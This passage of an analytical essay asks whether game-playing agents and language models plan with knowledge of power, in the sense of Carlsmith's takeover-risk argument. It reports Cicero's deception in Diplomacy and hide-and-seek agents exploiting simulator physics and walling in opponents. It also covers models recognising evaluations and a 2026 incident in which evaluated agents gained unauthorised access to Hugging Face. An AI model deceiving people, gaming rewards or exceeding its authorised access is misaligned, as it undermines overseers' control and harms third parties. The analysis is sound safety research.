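
### Did it win by persuading people?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 new games to find out how much Cicero's success depended on communication. Each game had two to four human players, with copies of Cicero in the other seats. The players knew a program was taking part. Before each negotiation they recorded the orders they intended to submit, and during it they marked messages they thought were lies.

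Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. They filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games even if every seat had had an equal chance. Cicero also finished with more centres than people playing the same power. As Austria, for example, it averaged 7.9 centres and humans averaged 1.0.

The researchers counted persuasion as successful if the recipient submitted a suggested order that had not been in their original plan. They also compared players' promises with their final orders.

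| | Cicero to humans | Humans to other humans |
|---|---|---|
| Successful persuasion attempts | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |

Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often. This counts against the description of Cicero as an expert liar, but not decisively. Only about half of the commitments flagged as broken had really been broken, and the software could not detect a broken promise of alliance or a strategic silence. Suspicion may also explain part of the gap in persuasion, because players could usually tell which opponents were Cicero by the end of a game and may have rejected advice from a program that they would have accepted from a person.

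In a separate experiment without human players, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero and allowed three of the copies to send messages. Depending on the game, these copies sent ordinary language, messages only about moves, or random messages from old games. The best form of communication added 0.2 centres compared with random messages, with a 95% interval of −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Tactics seem to matter much more than talk for Cicero, at least when it plays against itself. In a game with people, a player who sent random messages might well lose every ally.

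A program can also influence people without words. Zijlstra played against Diplodocus, Meta's program for the version of Diplomacy without conversation. In one game it entered his territory, then repeatedly gave his units support that had no tactical use. He took this as an offer of friendship and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus attacked at once. The moves lowered an expert's guard, though his account doesn't establish that the program made them for that purpose.

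### Language models without Cicero's planner

Cicero needed a specially built planner and a large collection of human games, but later projects have tried to manage with less. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduces software that lets any large language model play the full game, including the conversations. It also describes two systems from 2024, Richelieu, which improves through self-play, and DipLLM, which needs little additional training. Citing the findings of Wongkamjan and colleagues, the paper suggests that specialised training in communication may matter less than people had thought. It is uncertain whether this applies to the newer players, because Cicero's tactics were so strong that it could do well without being persuasive.

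A general language model is also harder to check for honesty. Cicero's planner records the orders it intends to submit, so researchers can compare every message with the plan behind it. A language model playing alone has no such record, and if researchers asked it for its plan, the answer could also be false. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, an older paper, avoids this problem by changing the game so that agents can negotiate binding contracts. A partner then doesn't have to trust them to do what they agreed.

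### A model of influence

Cicero predicts the consequences of its orders by simulating the current turn and estimating the final score, then submits the orders with the best predicted results, so it is a planner by Carlsmith's definition. Its messages fit the definition less completely. The planner chooses what to propose, and the value filter sometimes removes a draft because of its likely effect on the recipient, but most of the wording comes from imitating human players. Cicero still goes further than Carlsmith's example of a language model that merely writes out a business plan.

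Cicero models the board, the orders each player is likely to submit, and how a message may change those orders. Experienced players also cultivate relationships, but Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero doesn't model how its messages will affect a relationship over the rest of the game. It can calculate that a lie would help this turn, but not that the victim will distrust its promises three turns later.

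Cicero arguably has a small amount of strategic awareness. Carlsmith's definition includes power over humans, and Cicero's opponents in the league were real people. Unlike AlphaStar, Cicero was built to predict how people would respond, and it used those predictions to get their help.

The case that Cicero plans with an understanding of power is weak, because the only human behaviour in its plans is submitting orders in Diplomacy. Influence over a player is useful to it only for gaining centres before the game ends. Its language model learned from internet text, which contains plenty about computers and people switching them off, but the planner can't use that information. Carlsmith requires a system to plan with its knowledge of power, so knowledge confined to the language model doesn't count.

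Cicero has a limited model of itself. It estimates which orders other players will expect from it, given what it has told them. But this is a model of the country it plays, such as France or Austria, and doesn't include the program playing that country. In the ten-minute failure, for example, Cicero stopped running in the middle of a game, which its planner could not simulate as a possibility in any position. Afterwards its language model produced an excuse that a human player might give.

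Cicero therefore has no strategic awareness by Carlsmith's definition, but it has one ability that would be useful to a strategically aware system. It can estimate how a message will change what a person does and take that into account when deciding whether to send it.

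## Hide-and-seek and XLand: agents trained in many worlds

Most of the agents described so far learned one game at a time, so their models could cover only that game. Researchers have also trained agents in huge numbers of simulated worlds. This training could give an agent more skills, help it adapt faster to new tasks, or give it a model that covers more kinds of facts. Strategic awareness depends on what the model covers, but these experiments mostly measured skills and adaptation.

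### How agents create problems for one another

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) imagine a one-player version of Go in which the player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place them all along the edge of the board. Once the player has found it, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player adds white stones, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

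A curriculum is a sequence of tasks that directs learning. Leibo and colleagues call it an autocurriculum when the learners generate the sequence themselves by adapting to one another. If one player learns to attack early, the other has to learn to defend, and the first player then needs a new strategy. Agents explore without any special incentive, because their old behaviour stops working. An autocurriculum also saves researchers from designing every task by hand, a bottleneck that Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem".

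An autocurriculum can also cycle through the same strategies, a problem DeepMind built AlphaStar's league to prevent. Researchers call environments "open-ended" if they avoid this and keep producing new problems. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes open-ended tasks as ones that scale with the learner and require it to combine skills across a very large range of situations.

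### Six stages of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. Each team has one to three agents, and the arena contains random walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

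A game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers can't move for the first 96. After that, the hiders receive +1 on each step if all of them are hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp. The discount factor is 0.998, so a reward on the last step is still weighted by 0.998²⁴⁰ = 0.62 at the start. Training can therefore reinforce preparations that lead to reward only much later.

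The agents learned by model-free reinforcement learning and self-play. Baker and colleagues give the approximate number of games before each of the first five stages, and Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives the number for the sixth.

| Stage | New behaviour | Total games played |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From early in training |
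| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes they aren't using before they build | 458 million |

These numbers vary between runs. In a test of training speed, the standard set-up needed 132 million games, or 34 hours, to reach stage 4. Progress also depended on variety. With one agent per team and no walls, only two stages appeared.

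Baker and colleagues had expected stage 4 to be the last. The ride in stage 5, which they call box surfing, relies on a quirk of the simulation that lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground. If the agent grabs the box it is standing on, the box moves with it.

Packt Hub lists further exploits. Some hiders took a box and kept running away with it until the researchers penalised agents for leaving the play area. Others used flaws in the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena. Seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

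The agents didn't need to understand that they were in a simulator to learn these tricks. They had never experienced any other physics, so a box that moves with its rider was normal to them. Training reinforces any behaviour that wins, whether or not the designers intended it.

### Skills that didn't transfer

The agents gained skills over the six stages. To test whether they had also learned something more general, Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and compared them with untrained agents and with agents trained to explore for its own sake.

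The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and moving boxes to marked sites. They did slightly worse than the explorers at counting boxes that had gone out of sight. Most surprisingly, after hundreds of millions of games with forts, they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch.

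OpenAI concludes that the agents could move objects precisely in hide-and-seek but couldn't use this skill elsewhere without a lot of further training. Agents saved at stage 1, before any tool use, did about as well on the building tasks as agents from later stages. The autocurriculum therefore produced many skills but only a small and uneven gain in adaptation. Of the study's tests, the counting test came closest to measuring what the agents' model covers, and agents did best on it at stage 1 and worse afterwards.

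The results also leave open whether the agents plan. The agents don't use a search algorithm, and Baker and colleagues didn't look for plans in the agents' activations. A hider that locks up the ramps first may be predicting what the seekers would do with them, or it may have a stored habit that won more games. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine, asks whether such work produces agents fitted to one niche or agents that can solve problems they have never met. The transfer results are better evidence for the first.

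In one variant of the game, hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from the seekers. Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers couldn't move and walled them in with boxes. The hiders weren't directly rewarded for trapping seekers, but doing so was an effective way to protect the food, which is the logic of Carlsmith's argument about power. However, the behaviour took about 70 billion steps of training to appear, so it is poor evidence that the hiders worked it out by reasoning about power.

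### XLand: a generator of games

Hide-and-seek varies the arena but keeps the same goal, while DeepMind's XLand varies both. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand tasks, each built from a three-dimensional world, a goal for each player, and a set of other players. Goals combine simple conditions, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see an opponent". A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and an agent receives 1 point for every step on which its goal is met. The agent sees its goal but not its reward, so it must judge for itself whether it has succeeded.

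Worlds of 9×9 tiles alone have more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts. With about 200 elementary conditions and up to nine of them in each goal, there are more than 10³⁷ two-player games. These numbers are a poor measure of how many kinds of fact an agent has to learn, because every task is built from the same physics, the same three colours and four shapes of object, and relations such as being near, on, seeing or holding.

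An agent would learn nothing from most random tasks, because they are too easy or too hard for it. Before training the agent on a task, the system therefore has the agent and a player that acts at random each try it ten times. The hypothetical tasks below illustrate the selection, using example thresholds from the XLand paper. A task is selected only if the random player averages below 5 points and the agent beats it by at least 2 points in every attempt and never scores above 450.

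| Task | Random player's average | Agent's scores | Used for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near a sphere that is already close | 60 | 500 to 850 | No, too easy |
| Fetch a cube from behind a wall | 0 | 5 to 200 | Yes |
| Reach a high floor without a ramp | 0 | 0 | No, too hard for now |

As the agent improves, different tasks pass the test. The thresholds change too, because DeepMind trained several agents at once and regularly replaced weaker ones with copies of better ones, slightly altering the copies' settings. After each of five generations, the best agent became a teacher and an opponent for the next. The first two generations had a special reward for achieving a goal, undoing it and achieving it again, which encouraged them to experiment with objects. In a test of later training, removing task selection cut performance by about 65%.

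The curriculum in XLand thus has two sources. Opponents from earlier generations make games harder, as in hide-and-seek, and a program written by the researchers chooses which games the agents play.

### Results on games the agent had never played

Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks that they had kept out of training. It scored at least one point on 95% of them, and the rest were impossible even for a human. The range is impressive, but an agent earns one point by meeting the goal for a single step out of 900. The researchers also compared its scores with the best result from a mixture of trained agents, not with human scores. If that result counts as 100%, the final agent's median was 112%, and it scored at least 82% on nine-tenths of the tasks.

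The researchers also designed 42 tasks by hand, including capture the flag and hide-and-seek. The agent averaged 585 points, at least 65% of the best possible score. It had never trained on these games, although it had trained on related goals, such as seeing another player.

In one test, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a high floor that had no ramp leading to it. It threw objects around until a slab happened to land against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. In another, it had to arrange three cubes so that the purple one was near the other two, but those two weren't near each other. It shuffled the cubes for about 50 seconds, found an arrangement that worked, and stopped.

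Stooke and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation than planning, that the agent may have learned to disturb its surroundings when it doesn't know what to do. A habit of shuffling objects and stopping when the goal appears to be met would solve both puzzles. The agent would need to recognise success but not predict how to reach it.

The evidence that the agent chooses by predicted results is stronger when a goal offers alternatives. The network estimates how much reward the agent would earn by pursuing each option until the end of the game, and its design shifts its internal state towards an option whose estimate is higher than the estimate for the whole goal. In one game, the agent was carrying a black pyramid towards an orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. The estimate for placing the pyramid near the sphere rose sharply, and the agent put it there instead. The agent chose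 between predicted values, but the engineers built in the comparison, and the estimates don't show that the agent simulates the steps in between.

### Faster adaptation

XLand's training also helped agents learn new tasks. After another 100 million steps of training on a single new task, these agents often scored much higher, while agents that started from scratch often failed completely. The extra training took about 30 minutes of computing, but it amounts to about five months of play at normal speed, and a person would usually need a few minutes.

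DeepMind addressed this gap in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), which introduced an agent called AdA. AdA trained in a new version of XLand with about 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, in which objects can turn into other objects when they touch. The rules for these changes differ between tasks, and some rules are hidden. AdA gets several attempts at each task and keeps its memory between attempts, while its weights stay fixed.

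Suppose AdA's goal is to hold a purple cube, but the world doesn't contain one. On the first attempt, AdA might bring different objects together until a black pyramid and a yellow sphere turn into the cube. On the second, it can go straight to the pyramid and the sphere. Training rewards this because each task has new rules, so no fixed sequence of actions works for all of them.

DeepMind reported that AdA adapted to new tasks about as quickly as people did. This result measures faster adaptation directly, and the gain is much larger than in the hide-and-seek tests. It also implies that AdA's memory holds facts about the current task, such as which objects combine. These facts are new to AdA, but they are of a kind it knows from training, where it learned that objects combine. A few hours of play would not teach it about a kind of thing that XLand lacks.

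AdA's speed doesn't prove that it plans. As with the blocked corridor, it may instead have learned a general habit, such as trying something else after a failure.

### Foraging without an explicit world model

Simmons-Edler and colleagues looked for planning in agents that have to survive. In their simulation, ForageWorld, an agent moves through a 96×96 grid but sees only the 9×11 area around it. It has to find water, hunt cows, which become scarce where it has eaten them, sleep, and avoid predators. Each arena has a new layout. On every step, the agent receives a reward of 0.5 if its health, food, drink and energy are all above half, and 0.3 if one of them is below.

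The agents are model-free networks with a memory. In a new arena, they explore in widening loops and later return directly to places where they found food. The researchers analysed which food patch an agent would visit, using its history up to 50 steps before it ate there. Agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators, so they seem to combine several remembered facts when choosing where to go.

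The researchers then used a linear method, much like a probe, to predict an agent's future position from its memory. Their predictions were better than chance for up to 50 to 100 steps ahead. They interpret this as evidence that the agent plans implicitly, in a complex environment and without a world model.

The evidence is weaker than that description suggests. The agents were also trained to report their current position relative to the start. When the researchers removed this task, they could no longer predict positions better than chance. At least this part of the agents' model therefore came from the added task, not from the reward for survival alone.

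The predicted positions needn't be part of a plan either, because an agent's current position alone helps to predict its later one. The researchers compared their predictions with a baseline that used how far agents usually move, but this doesn't rule out that explanation. They also didn't test whether changing the network's memory would make the agent choose a different patch, whereas Bush and colleagues did a similar test with routes in Sokoban. The study gives good evidence of memory and of choices that weigh several factors, but only suggestive evidence of planning.

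Removing the position task also hurt performance in large arenas but not in small ones. A richer model can therefore help an agent survive even if the survival reward alone doesn't produce that model. Similarly, Anand and colleagues found that extra prediction tasks improved MuZero's performance on new levels.

### Generated worlds and learned simulators

Programmers wrote the rules of XLand and ForageWorld, but a more recent approach is to learn the simulator itself, often from video. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains that an agent can plan with a learned simulator while it acts, or researchers can use the simulator to generate experience for training a policy. MuZero plans with its learned model while it acts. Training a policy on simulated experience is another form of amortized planning, because the simulation happens before the agent has to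 act.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned a model of the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing it. The researchers trained a policy inside that model, without any practice in the real game. When they tested it in the real game, it succeeded in mining a diamond, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, in fewer than 1% of attempts. This shows that the method can work over very long sequences, but not that it works reliably. The model covers far more visual detail than MuZero's, but only for one game.

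Genie 3, a DeepMind system from the same year, generates a world from a written description and lets a user or an agent move around in it for a few minutes. DeepMind tested an agent called SIMA 2 in some of these worlds, and the agent could follow instructions in surroundings it had never seen. SIMA 2 also follows instructions in many commercial video games, and DeepMind reported that it completed about twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

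SIMA 2 uses Gemini, a language model trained on an enormous amount of text and images, so its success isn't a clean test of training in many worlds. When it recognises an unfamiliar object or understands an unusual instruction, the knowledge may come from Gemini rather than from playing games. The results measure a gain in skills and some ability to handle new places, but they don't separate what each kind of training added to the agent's model.

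### Rivals, scarce resources and ways to be stopped

These worlds contain more of the ingredients of power than a chessboard does.

| World | Other agents | Scarce resources | Ways to be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | Teammates and opponents | Boxes and ramps, which a team can lock | Opponents can trap an agent behind boxes |
| XLand | One or two other players | Objects that several players may want | A tag removes a player for three seconds |
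| ForageWorld | Predators and prey | Food that runs low | The agent dies if its health reaches zero |

XLand comes closest to Carlsmith's question about what would happen if a system tried to stop humans from turning it off. A player can use a gadget to tag another, who disappears for three seconds and returns at the starting point. An agent that is already meeting its goal loses about 22 points in those three seconds, plus whatever it loses on the way back. Training therefore gives agents a reason to avoid being tagged and to tag rivals first. Stooke and colleagues saw their agent tag players who were holding an object it needed, regardless of what those players intended to do with it.

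An agent could learn this from the points alone. It might represent only that a player with a gadget nearby means fewer points, much as MuZero could represent the technician at the desk with a single number. No one has tested whether XLand's agents have a general concept of being stopped that covers tags, locked doors and anything else that keeps them from acting.

XLand's agent estimates the value of different options, and AdA's quick adaptation suggests that it keeps track of how the current world works. The evidence of prediction is weaker for the hide-and-seek and foraging agents. XLand's agent also has a built-in mechanism for preferring options with higher estimates, but nobody has shown by intervention that the other agents choose by predicting results. They may meet the close-enough standard in worlds like those they trained in, but the failed transfer from forts to shelters shows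 how narrow that range can be.

These agents' models cover objects, places, other agents and, in ForageWorld, the agent's own hunger and fatigue. This is a wider range of facts than in most of the earlier cases, and it includes a kind of self-model. But that self-model represents the agent as a body on a grid, and what happens to a simulated body, such as being tagged in XLand, doesn't affect the processors running the agent.

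The agents trained in hide-and-seek, XLand and ForageWorld showed no knowledge of the computers and people outside their simulations, and their training gave them no information about either. A world generated by Genie 3 could contain a picture of a data centre, but an agent trained only there would have no reason to connect the picture with its own computation. SIMA 2's language model, by contrast, was trained on text that describes real computers and the people who run them.

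## Language models trained further by reinforcement learning

A language model first learns from text about the real world, so it can know a great deal about computers before it takes its first action, unlike an agent trained only in simulated worlds. Companies then use reinforcement learning to train it on tasks that take many steps, such as fixing software.

Carlsmith counts a system as strategically aware only if it plans with what it knows, so broad knowledge isn't enough. In 2021, he thought existing AI systems fell short in planning, strategic awareness or both.

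### What pretraining supplies

The first stage, pretraining, teaches a network to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Suppose a news report contains the sentence "The regulator closed the data centre, and by midnight its servers were offline." A network that gave "offline" a probability of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.69 for that token, and one that gave it 0.01 has a penalty of 4.61. Over a huge amount of text, the network lowers its penalty by learning how data centres, regulators and shutdowns work.

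After this stage, a large model can already answer questions about what people do with more computing power, how institutions make decisions, and what happens when an operator turns a machine off. These are the subjects of Carlsmith's two test questions. No one has to reward the model for learning about them, because people write about them. (Some researchers propose relying less on human data, which would weaken this source of knowledge.)

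Cicero's language model also had some knowledge of power, but its planner could consider only orders in Diplomacy. Many language-model agents instead use one network to hold the knowledge, write the plan and choose the action, so nothing in the design keeps knowledge of power out of the plans. The model could therefore plan with this knowledge, but the design doesn't prove that it does.

### Learning from whole attempts

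A common form of reinforcement learning for language models has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. Each attempt i receives a reward Rᵢ, and its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model tries to fix a bug eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, without needing a value function or a simulation of the future.

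If all eight attempts fail, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. Pretraining helps by making some early attempts succeed. A network that produced random text would almost never fix a bug. AlphaZero didn't need this help, because even random games of chess end in a result. AlphaStar needed similar help and relied on human games to find strategies worth reinforcing.

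Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to look as if it is planning. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with two billion weights to write a short forecast before it acted, including its chance of success. They trained it first on examples of such forecasts and then with reinforcement learning. The model learned the format, but its forecasts were often poorly grounded or misleading.

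To fix this, they added an earlier stage of training. They took records of agents at work and inserted summaries of what happened later, along with estimates of the chance of success. The model had to predict each summary from the events before it. During reinforcement learning, they then rewarded forecasts whose key terms appeared in what the agent went on to do, and scored the stated chance of success q with

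reward = I − (q − I)²

Here I is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. A model that states 80% gets 0.96 after a success and −0.64 after a failure. On search and mathematics tasks, the full method did better than the other training methods tested.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the later stages of training work well for drawing out abilities a model already has but poorly for adding new ones. The Sokoban network learned to plan from rewards alone, so this can't be a general rule about reinforcement learning. But that network practised a single puzzle for a very long time, and language models usually get much less practice at any one task. Zhang and colleagues' result also comes from one small model. It still shows that a written forecast is weak evidence of planning unless someone checks whether the forecast is accurate and affects the action.

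### Does the model use what it knows?

Suppose an agent processes files all day, and in half of the trials a notice among the files warns that the machine will shut down for maintenance at noon. If the agent saves its work just before noon in those trials but not in the others, it is using a fact about its own shutdown to choose an action. Asking the agent what a shutdown would do tests only whether it has the knowledge. It might write "the machine stops at noon" in its reasoning and still not save its work.

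Most of the evidence from real models is less direct. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported on an experimental training run focused on capabilities. Signs that the model recognised an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% during the run. The measure depends on the model mentioning in its written reasoning that it might be in a test.

Such a measure can miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. It can also rise because the model writes more about its circumstances, even if it is no better at telling tests from real work. For example, a model that suspects a test in 20% of evaluations and 20% of real tasks can't tell them apart. A model that remarks on being tested also may not act on that belief. The result is evidence that training for capabilities can change how often a model brings up its own situation. It doesn't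 show where the model learned that AI systems are tested, an idea that is common in pretraining text.

A security incident in July 2026 is more direct evidence of use. During a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to work out how the evaluation scored them. They seem to have planned towards a goal outside their assigned task, and they gained unauthorised access along the way. But METR inferred the agents' motives afterwards, which is weaker evidence than a controlled change like the maintenance notice.

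The incident led OpenAI to build a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its flagship model, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. Astra probably knows at least as much as Sol about breaking into computers, so the difference suggests that two models with similar knowledge can use it very differently. However, OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and Astra may have recognised its purpose.

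### Working out the rules of a new game

Pretraining text covers computer security at length, so success in that field doesn't show whether a model can work out how something unfamiliar behaves. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced 135 small games to test this. Each game shows a grid of coloured cells and offers at most seven kinds of action. Players have to discover the rules and the goal themselves. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, and relied on basic ideas such as objects that persist and collide, so factual knowledge from text should help little.

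The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the AI takes a, the AI's score for that level is

score = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above human efficiency. An AI that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 gets only 25%, which penalises trial and error. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an AI that matches people on the first three and fails the other two scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%.

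When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was released in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Two set-ups, two kinds of memory

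The two set-ups use different harnesses. A harness is the program that passes each picture of the game to the model and sends the model's action back to the game. It also determines what the model can remember from one action to the next.

OpenAI had looked into this in July, after Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

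ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness. Its Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's maker, which preserve hidden reasoning and compress long conversations. Astra's scores also depend on its reasoning effort, a setting for how much it reasons before it answers:

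| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scores 7.8% and Astra scores 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

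Astra's weights are the same in both columns, so comparing the columns is a crude kind of intervention. It shows that Astra's play depends heavily on what it can keep from earlier turns, but not which part of that memory matters. A more precise test would change one line in Astra's notes, such as the position of an exit, and check whether Astra then goes to the wrong place. ARC Prize doesn't report such a test.

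### Models and plans that Astra writes down

Astra's notes look like a model of the game. They use a shorthand that Astra invented to record where objects are, how they interact, and which actions should come next. In one game, Astra wrote a plan to extend one coloured mechanism, retract another, and then shorten the first.

ARC Prize also examined Astra in a third set-up, which let it run its own code. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of moving patrols. Another program checked the predictions against what happened in the game. In other games, Astra wrote search algorithms and planners. It worked out the rules and wrote the search itself, whereas DeepMind's engineers gave AlphaZero both. ARC Prize cautions that these results measure the model and its tools together.

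Astra's efficiency is further evidence that it plans with a model. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observes that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have figured out how a game works. A simple model-free agent, like the one that keeps turning into a blocked corridor, would improve more gradually as it corrected its stored values.

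The benchmark's games have fixed goals and deterministic rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize says the games don't capture the complexity of the real world and that it isn't claiming Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

### Separating the two stages

In March, the ARC Prize Foundation argued that reasoning models can automate a field only if the pretrained model knows enough about it and the field provides an exact way to check answers. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. Zhang and colleagues' findings suggest the same. Astra's success is harder to explain this way, because the games were designed to make prior knowledge unhelpful.

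Astra may still have practised on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, when tested on an earlier ARC benchmark, used that benchmark's code for colours although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model's training included ARC data. For ARC-AGI-3, it bases official scores on private games that differ from the public ones, so memorised solutions wouldn't help much. But practice on thousands of other games could have taught Astra general habits for exploring a new one, which would be a real ability but a narrower one than the score might suggest.

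Older results don't separate the effects of the training stages either. The foundation reports that models without extended reasoning still do poorly on its first benchmark, from 2019, while reasoning models do well. Reasoning models have had more reinforcement learning, but they also compute more before answering, so either could explain the difference. A better experiment would compare copies of one model from before and after reinforcement learning, with the same tools, memory and time. It could include tasks like the one with the maintenance notice, to test whether training made the model more likely to use what it already knew about shutdown.

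Pretraining supplied most of what these models know about computers, companies and evaluations, while reinforcement learning rewarded them for completing long tasks. It is much less clear which stage taught them to build a model of an unfamiliar situation and plan with it.

### A model running with its tools

With its tools, Astra predicts the consequences of its actions, sometimes in readable code. The evidence that it uses these predictions to choose its actions is mostly behavioural but strong, because Astra solves unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people need. We can predict its play well by treating it as a planner, so it meets the close-enough standard in these games.

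A language model's world model covers far more than that of any agent trained only on games. It includes computing power, money, laws and organisations, because people write about all of them. Whether these models meet Carlsmith's requirement of advanced capability is also a serious question, since his list of tasks that bring power includes hacking and engineering.

The model can include the system itself, but it doesn't do so automatically. Most pretraining text about AI describes earlier systems, so a system has to work out its own circumstances from its instructions and from what its tools do. For example, it learns from the prompt published with ARC-AGI-3 that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn. Astra's dense notes make good use of this, which could mean that Astra plans around the limits of its own memory. The notes could also be a habit that training rewarded, like the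 Sokoban network's walking in circles.

These models also know that people test AI systems and can shut them down. AlphaZero and the other game-playing agents lacked such knowledge, which ruled out strategic awareness, but that reason doesn't apply to these models. The Hugging Face incident suggests that agents sometimes act on what they know about their evaluators, but it doesn't show how often they use what they know about power when they plan. ARC-AGI-3 can't measure this either, because its games contain no operators to resist and no computing power to gain.

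## Whether broader training would bring a model of power

Today's language models learned about computers, companies and shutdown mainly from text. Agents trained only in simulated worlds, even worlds as varied as XLand's, have shown no such knowledge. Perhaps those worlds were still too limited, and an agent that had to pursue many goals in a richer one would have to learn how power works there. A theorem published in 2025 lends this some support by showing that an agent can't be good at a wide range of goals without learning how its environment behaves.

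### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at enough multi-step goals contains a model of its environment, whatever its design or training. An outsider can extract the model from the agent's choices alone.

The agent receives a goal and then acts. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then starting the dishwasher, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. A competent robot attempts the repair if it is likely to work and looks for the engineer otherwise, so its choice indicates whether the repair is likely to work.

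Competence here means a bounded failure rate. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof uses either-or choices to make measurements. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability P, and an experimenter tells a robot to turn left or right and then pull the lever 100 times. If the robot turns left, it succeeds if the hatch opens at most r times, and if it turns right, it succeeds if the hatch opens more than r times. The robot can't influence how often the hatch opens, so its only decision is which way to turn.

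At r = 0, turning right is almost certain to succeed. The experimenter raises r in steps of one and notes when the robot switches to turning left. If P = 0.7, a perfect robot turns right up to r = 69 and left from r = 70, so the experimenter estimates P as about 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome produces a full model of the environment.

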